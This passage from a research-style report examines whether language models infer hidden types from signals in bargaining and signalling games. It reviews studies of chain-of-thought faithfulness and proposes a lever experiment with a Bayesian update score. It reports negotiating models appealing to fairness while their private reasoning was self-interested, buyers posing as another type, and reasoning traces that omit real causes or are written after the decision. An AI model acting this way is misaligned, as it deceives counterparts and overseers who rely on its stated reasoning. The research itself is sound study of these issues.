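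Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units, the average of 80 and 40. This suits neither type of buyer and would waste about $366 of the possible joint profit with either. The sellers had not yet seen the buyer do anything, so they failed to draw out information rather than failing to read it.

The final quantities suited the buyer's type whoever moved first, so the contract reflected the buyer's information. This could have happened without the seller inferring anything. The seller's profit is the payment minus $30 per unit, whatever the buyer's demand, so the seller can accept an order for 80 units without considering what it reveals about the buyer.

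Inferring demand from the order should instead help the seller charge more. High-demand buyers paid $2.57 more per unit than low-demand buyers when buyers moved first, and slightly less when sellers moved first. The $2.57 gap is close to the benchmark's average of $2.43, as one would expect if sellers had inferred demand from the order and raised their price. But the buyer's first offer also named a payment, which strongly predicted the final payment, so high-demand buyers may have paid more just because they opened with higher offers. Revealing demand early didn't shorten the bargaining either, since it took about three rounds whichever side moved first.

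The buyers' attempts to pretend suggest that they understood part of the game. Liang and Xu had a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classify each buyer's turns from the messages and private reasoning. On average, high-demand buyers posed as the other type in 13.8% of their turns and low-demand buyers in 1.3%, which fits the incentives. But high-demand buyers should have pretended most when they were much less patient than the seller. Buyers in that setting get only about 13% of the profit in the benchmark, and pretending is profitable when their share is below 20%. Instead, high-demand buyers pretended least in that setting (9.2% of turns) and most when both sides were patient (17.8%), where the benchmark share is about half.

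The sellers' prompt instructed them to "infer the buyer's type from their behavior" and to update the stated 50% belief during the negotiation. Success would therefore show only that a model can make the inference when asked to, as with Kong and colleagues' navigation prompt.

### Messages that cost nothing

The bargaining models could attach a written message to each offer. Messages are free, so a high-demand buyer could claim to have low demand without forgoing any purchases. A seller should therefore treat such a claim as weaker evidence of low demand than a small order.

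The buyers rarely lied about their demand. The classifier found that low-demand buyers stated or hinted at their true type in 52% of their turns on average, while high-demand buyers falsely presented themselves as low-demand in 4%. Taken at face value, these rates give a claim of low demand a likelihood ratio of about 13, which would raise a seller's estimated probability of low demand from 50% to 93%. However, in more than half of all turns, buyers or sellers appealed to fairness while their private reasoning was purely self-interested.

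Liang and Xu then ran another 2,160 negotiations with numerical offers only. The models reached agreement in 96.4% of them, down from 98.9% with messages, and realized 92.8% of the possible joint profit, down from 95.4%. Buyers' average share hardly changed, at 53.5% with messages and 54.8% without, but removing messages raised GPT-4o mini's share as a buyer by 24 percentage points and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by about 5. The models could evidently reach suitable contracts from the offers alone, and the messages mainly affected how some of them divided the profit.

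Free claims were also informative in the online shop. Without warrants, sellers claimed high quality for every high-quality unit but for only about a third of the low-quality units, a likelihood ratio of about three. If all sellers had maximized profit, the claim would have been uninformative. But buyers gained an average of $2.60 from a unit with a free high-quality claim, compared with $1 from a unit described as low-quality. They therefore had a good reason to accept free claims, whether or not they understood why a bond is more reliable.

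A receiver may reasonably believe cheap talk when the senders are language models. These senders told the truth more often than their payoffs would predict, probably because of their training. But the same trust could lower the receiver's payoff with another model, or with the same model under different instructions.

### Why a good deal doesn't prove good inference

An uninformed seller can do well in the supply-contract game by ignoring everything the buyer does. Suppose the seller always insists on $45 per unit and offers only orders of 80 or 40 units. A high-demand buyer does better with 80, which gives the seller $1,200, or 56% of the joint profit. A low-demand buyer does better with 40, which gives the seller $600, or 62%. If buyers accept these terms, the seller's share slightly exceeds the benchmark average of about 55%, even though the seller never revises the initial 50% estimate.

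GPT-5.2 made $931 on average when it sold to the weaker GPT-5 mini, and GPT-5 mini made $680 when the roles were reversed. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's advantage to holding out longer, and negotiations did last about 0.4 rounds longer when it was selling. A seller could hold out without inferring anything about the buyer's demand.

A buyer's success is even weaker evidence of inference, because buyers already know their own demand and the seller's costs. Gemini 3 Pro did best against the other companies' top models, keeping 67% of the profit as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Liang and Xu found that it opened with aggressive demands and that its results as a buyer were further from the benchmark than those of its two rivals.

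Some of the division of profit seems to reflect habits that differ between companies' models. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers kept about 70% of the profit among Alibaba's models, 50% among Google's and 40% among OpenAI's. The order stayed the same when Liang and Xu removed the discount rates, which set how patient each agent should be, from the prompt. Without messages, buyers still kept the most among Alibaba's models, but they kept more among OpenAI's models than Google's, at about 52% against 46%. In the main sample, the discount rates accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the experiment's main factors could explain.

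### Which results bear on inference

The most direct evidence on whether models read signals comes from the customers in the expert markets, and it is negative. They saw the prices and could refuse them, and to choose well they had to think about the expert's incentives. But their choices depended on how high the prices were. GPT-4o failed similarly in the refund-bonus game, where investors noticed the extra money but not what the offer revealed. The customers were played by a newer model, but only one, and the prices it saw differed in several ways at once. A sharper comparison would offer customers either prices of 3 and 7 or prices of 4 and 6. Both pairs average 5, but only the first removes the expert's temptation to cheat.

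The buyers' opening orders show that models' actions can reliably reveal what they privately know. They don't show that the models meant to send a signal, since each buyer would place the same order based on its sales forecast alone. The attempts to pass as a low-demand buyer are better evidence that models consider what the other side will conclude, but those attempts were uncommon and didn't become more common when the incentive grew.

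The fall in deception in the online shop could come from the threat of a penalty, the wording of the instructions, or both, and it would look the same even if no buyer had ever noticed a warrant. The division of profit in the bargaining games is even weaker evidence of inference, because prompted patience and company-specific habits can produce the same division without inference.

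## What written reasoning shows, and how to isolate the inference

Prices, profits and funding rates are several steps removed from what a model inferred. A reasoning trace seems much closer.

A model may refuse to invest for many reasons, and its reasoning trace can rule some of them out. In the queue game, GPT-4o's traces contained a formula that valued the product at $1.75 however long the queue was. Its purchases alone could not have located the mistake so precisely. Traces can also show whether a model considered the sender's motives. In the refund-bonus game, an experimenter could count the traces in which the model estimates how often each type of inventor offers the bonus, those in which it mentions what the inventor stands to lose, and those in which it uses a revised probability in the final comparison. Kong and colleagues did not report such counts.

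But nothing guarantees that a trace matches the process that produced the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that the developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded correct answers in the right format without checking whether the trace was a valid derivation. A trace may omit an inference the model made, or include one that had no effect on the choice.

### Causes that traces leave out

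Researchers usually test for omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the answers. If the answer changes, the hint was a cause, so a faithful trace should mention it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

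A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. Experimenters should therefore read the trace rather than rely on the model's closing explanation. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. It also notes that a trace may name the hint, for instance in a final check, even though the hint played no part in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, so no single sentence would reveal it.

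An investor who never mentions the inventor's incentives may therefore still have inferred something from the refund bonus. But using a hint takes one step, while interpreting a bonus takes several, and a model that needs to write those steps down can't easily leave them out. If GPT-4o doesn't mention the incentives, that is fairly good evidence that it made no inference, especially since its choices suggest the same. It is weaker evidence for a newer model that might do the reasoning without writing it down.

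### Reasoning that changes nothing

A model can also keep writing out deliberation after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: from the model's internal activity, by cutting the trace short and making the model answer, and by having another model read the text so far. On questions that mostly tested recall, the first two methods predicted the answer long before the third could. On graduate-level science questions, all three improved at about the same pace for DeepSeek-R1, as one would expect if the model needed the reasoning. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the methods was only about half smaller than on the recall questions.

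Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar mismatch across nine models. The internal answer a model had apparently settled on agreed with the progress of its trace at only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing as if it were undecided.

Sometimes a model's decision comes before any written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use an external tool. In some cases they could read the decision from a model's internal activity before it had written a word. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

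An investor could similarly decide to invest because of the bonus, then write out a prior, two likelihoods and a posterior to justify the decision. GPT-4o may have done this in its successful run of the refund-bonus game, since the prompt told it to write exactly those things.

### Checking a trace by changing it

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a reasoning trace matters by stopping the trace after every step and having the model finish it 50 times from there. A step mattered if adding it made the original answer much more likely. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, a very small reasoning model, on 100 stories, asking it to judge whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, compared with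 15% when it was given a hint that suggested the answer.

It is hard to tell from the text of a reasoning trace which steps affect the final answer. In one mathematics trace, two steps raised the possibility of an error in similar words. One left the chance of the final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked several language models to pick out the steps that mattered, and even the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A researcher who tries to identify which sentence in an investor's trace led to the investment is attempting the same task.

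This measure can miss necessary steps. A model that always gets a calculation right will redo it in every rerun, so the original calculation appears to make no difference. Changing the content of a step avoids that problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into traces, such as a resolution to avoid mentioning Lincoln. DeepSeek-R1's rate of expected answers fell from 99.7% to 43.6% when the inserted reasoning was plausible and to 26.4% when it was extreme. The text of a trace can therefore affect the answer, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence only 35.3% of the time for plausible insertions and 5.1% for extreme ones.

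An experimenter could do the same with a model acting as an investor. They could stop the trace just after the model puts the chance of a good invention at 67%, change the figure to 50%, and let the model continue. If it invests just as often without correcting the figure, the calculation probably did not determine its choice.

Editing the prompt is easier. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds odd behavior and tests explanations for it by changing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of some code in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The random bonus is an edit of this kind, since it changes only who or what decided on the bonus.

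Asking a model what it would have done is a poor substitute for making the edit. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior, and their predictions improved. But a different model trained on the same data made these predictions just as well, so the models did not seem to have any special access to their own workings.

### Beliefs in a model's internal activity

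With open models, researchers can look for a belief without relying on what the model writes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* used linear probes to do this. These are simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers inside the language model just before it acts. The probes were more accurate than the model's statements for four of the five quantities tested. So a model that reports a 50% chance may contain better information than it states.

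A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to suggest a different opponent strategy, its play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The result for gpt-oss 20B at poker was close to chance.

In the refund-bonus game, good inventions carry a chosen bonus more often, so a probe trained to predict quality could succeed merely by detecting that the prompt mentions a bonus. The researchers checked for a similar problem by training a simple predictor on the visible facts of their game. It predicted an opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but predicted the opponent's type no better than chance. For the refund bonus, an experimenter could train the probe on prompts that state the invention's quality outright, then check whether its estimate of quality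 rises after a chosen bonus but not after a random one.

Outsiders can't run probes on most leading models because companies don't give access to the models' internal activity. More general tools for describing that activity may not help much. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three such tools, and none improved its predictions of which prompt edits would change another model's behavior. Most tests will therefore have to rely on stated beliefs, choices and controlled changes to the game.

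### A game with a known answer

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates inferring a belief from using one. Models played repeated hide-and-seek against programs with known rules, so the researchers could calculate each program's belief and how likely it was to make each move. When they told GPT-5.4 what the program believed, its agreement with the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. When the model had to infer that belief from past moves alone, its reports were less accurate than always answering 50%. The game had no hidden type that affected the payoffs, but the method also suits a signalling game.

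Suppose a sender is equally likely to be type K or type R. The receiver earns 100 points for accepting a type K sender, nothing for accepting a type R sender, and 60 points for refusing either. The receiver should therefore accept only if the chance of type K is above 60%.

Before the receiver decides, the sender may press a lever. A type K sender who presses it has a 20% chance of losing 100 points, and a type R sender has a 60% chance. The lost points go to a third party, so the receiver has no financial reason to want the lever pressed. The sender wins a prize if the receiver accepts. A new prize is drawn each round, with every amount from 0 to 100 points equally likely, and only the sender sees it.

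The sender is a program written on the assumption that the receiver will accept after a press and refuse otherwise, so it presses whenever the prize is larger than the expected loss, which is 20 points for type K and 60 for type R. Type K therefore presses 80% of the time and type R 40%, a likelihood ratio of two, and a press raises the chance of type K from one-half to two-thirds. Accepting is then worth about 67 points and refusing 60, so a receiver who reasons well accepts, which matches the assumption.

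The game uses letters and a lever because words such as "bonus" or "good project" could suggest the answer. Its rules and payoffs are new, so a model has no published result to remember. Letters can still bias a model's choice. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, some models favored an action because its label was "A", and they still favored "A" when the researchers changed the order. The experimenter should therefore swap the labels in half the runs.

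One version of the instructions gives only the payoffs and the program's rule, so the receiver has to work out how often each type presses. Another version also gives those rates, 80% and 40%. A model that succeeds only when given the rates can update its belief but can't derive the rates from the sender's incentives.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a control condition, the lever is pressed at random in 60% of rounds, regardless of the sender's type. This matches the program's average rate, and all payments stay the same. A receiver who understands the game should leave the probability at 50% and refuse. As with the random refund bonus, any response to the lever in this condition comes from something other than inference.

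The experimenter should then vary the cost of pressing for each type, and state in the instructions that the program's assumption about the receiver stays the same throughout.

| Risk of loss, K | Risk of loss, R | K presses | R presses | Chance of K after a press | Chance of K after no press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
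| 20% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 33% | 75% |

A model that treats any costly action as a good sign will get the second row wrong, because pressing there is costly for both types and reveals nothing. A model that has only learned to associate the lever with good outcomes will get the last row wrong, because a press there is a bad sign.

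The last column covers rounds in which the sender could have pressed the lever but didn't. In the main version of the game, this should lower the chance of type K to 25%, a bigger change than a press produces. As in the refund-bonus experiment, the receiver's choice won't show whether it made this inference, because even a receiver who learns nothing should refuse for 60 points. If refusing earns 40 points instead, a receiver who still puts the chance at 50% should accept, and one who has lowered it to 25% should refuse.

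### Asking for the probability

The experimenter asks the receiver how likely type K is, both before and after revealing whether the sender pressed the lever. Asking can change how a model plays, so some receivers should choose without being asked. Xie and colleagues sometimes had models write down an estimate of the opponent's strategy and next move before acting. This raised GPT-5.4's score as the hider by 9 points per 50-round match. Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 to 32 points lower against one simple opponent when it wrote down estimates, but those runs also differed in other ways.

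The experimenter should write several versions of the instructions, varying the wording and the order of facts, and sample many answers to each. About 80 independent answers per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the students' investment rates of 59% and 79%. The result should also hold across most of the versions, because even thousands of answers to one prompt can't rule out that the prompt itself caused the result.

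### Scoring the update

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between a model's changes in log-odds and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. Log-odds are convenient because the correct change is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever the prior. But the correlation doesn't show whether the changes are the right size, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a 1.

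A score based on size is more useful here:

score = (log-odds after − log-odds before) ÷ log(likelihood ratio)

A score of 0 means the model inferred nothing, and 1 means it updated by the correct amount. A negative score means it updated in the wrong direction, and a score above 1 means it updated too much.

Suppose a receiver starts at 0.50 and reports 0.58 after a press, when the correct answer is two-thirds. Using natural logarithms, the log-odds rise from 0 to log(0.58/0.42), or 0.323. The correct rise is log(2), or 0.693. The score is 0.323 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.47, which means the receiver made slightly less than half the correct update. It would still refuse, because 0.58 is below the 0.60 needed to accept.

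The score uses the receiver's own prior, which separates a wrong prior from a wrong update. A receiver that starts at 0.40 and moves to 0.57 scores about 0.99. Its prior for how common the types are was wrong, but it drew the correct inference from the lever.

The correct change in the random condition is zero, so the observed change can't be divided by it. The experimenter should instead report the observed change itself and subtract it from the change in the chosen condition before dividing. A receiver that moves from 0.50 to 0.58 after both chosen and random presses then scores 0 instead of 0.47, because it responds to the lever and not to the sender's decision.

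Small cost gaps make individual scores unreliable. When the correct answer is 57%, a model that rounds to 55% scores 0.70 and one that rounds to 60% scores 1.41. The slope of a line fitted to the changes from all the cost gaps gives a steadier overall score. Answers of 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the experimenter needs to set a rule for them in advance, such as counting them as 1% and 99%. The spread of scores also matters, because an average of 0.5 could come from a model that always makes half the update or one that makes the full update half the time.

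To test whether a low score is specific to learning from other people's choices, the experimenter can give the model the same numbers without a sender. One urn has 80% red balls and the other 40%, and the experimenter picks an urn at random and draws a red ball. If the model reports 67% in the urn problem but 58% in the lever problem, it has trouble learning from the sender's choice. If it reports 58% in both, cursedness is not needed to explain the result.

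### Finding the step that failed

To read a costly signal, the receiver must see that the costs differ, predict who will send the signal, update its belief about the sender and then act. The experimenter can ask a fresh copy of the model about each step, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. Giving a copy the correct result of one step shows whether it can complete the rest, as Xie and colleagues did when they supplied the opponent's belief.

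The table assumes the main version of the game, where the correct answer is 67% after a chosen press, 50% after a random press and 25% after no press. Refusing earns 60 points.

| Belief after a chosen press | Belief after a random press | Choice after a chosen press | What else the model does | Step that most likely failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Refuses | Thinks both types run the same risk | Seeing that the costs differ |
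| 50% | 50% | Refuses | Knows the risks but expects both types to press equally often | Predicting who will press |
| 50% | 50% | Refuses | Predicts 80% and 40%, and solves the urn problem | Treating the press as evidence when updating |
| 58% | 50% | Refuses | Also reports 58% for the urn | Updating by the right amount |
| 67% | 67% | Accepts | Also accepts after a random press | Considering who or what pressed the lever; the correct belief is luck |
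| 50% | 50% | Accepts | Also accepts after a random press | Inference and action; something other than the stated belief drives the choice |
| 67% | 50% | Refuses | Also refuses when told the chance is 67% | Acting on the belief |
| 67% | 50% | Accepts | Stays at 50% after no press | Reading silence |
| 67% | 50% | Accepts | Falls to 25% after no press | None |

Real results will be harder to interpret, since a model may fail at more than one step. A model that states 50% but accepts only after a chosen press is also a difficult case. It may have made an inference it can't report, which a probe could help detect in an open model.

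### Being correct and being human-like

An investor using a model to choose projects wants it to score 1, but a researcher forecasting the public's reaction wants it to score the same as the public would, mistakes included.

The refund-bonus experiment shows how far apart these targets can be. Given how the student inventors behaved, a perfect calculator with no negative report would have backed every chosen bonus and no random one, a gap of 100 percentage points. The students' gap was 20 points. A model whose reasoning kept improving would therefore match the human result at some point and then move away from it.

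Models that match people's choices in one game don't reliably match them in another. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models in the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. So a player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

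People typically asked for 17, which takes three steps of this reasoning. Over 1,000 sessions per model, the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, and every model's distribution of answers differed significantly from that of the 108 human players. Yet earlier studies found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, an older game that also tests how many steps ahead a player thinks. Gao and colleagues suspect that memory helped the models in that game, since they could generally recall the instructions for classic games of this kind but not those for the money request game.

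The models also differed from people when the rules changed. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also gets the extra 20 shekels if the other asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't change their answers. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better, but matching people in a famous game would still be weak evidence that a model would match them in an unfamiliar one.

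The human answer is not necessarily the correct one, because the best request depends on what the opponent asks for. Against someone who asks for 20, a request for 19 earns 39 shekels and a request for 17 earns 17. Against someone who asks for 18, a request for 19 earns 19 and a request for 17 earns 37. A model that differs from people may therefore have reasoned badly or may have expected a different opponent. Its explanation may not show which, because Gao and colleagues found discrepancies between the reasons that models gave and what they did.

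The only approach that reproduced the human distribution was fine-tuning GPT-4o on human answers to the same game. Such a model can match people by learning which answers they give, without reasoning as they do. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the students' refund-bonus result, but Kong and colleagues judged its reasoning to be unlike the students'.

To use the lever game as a test of human-likeness, researchers would first have to run it on people, then compare both the average score and the spread.
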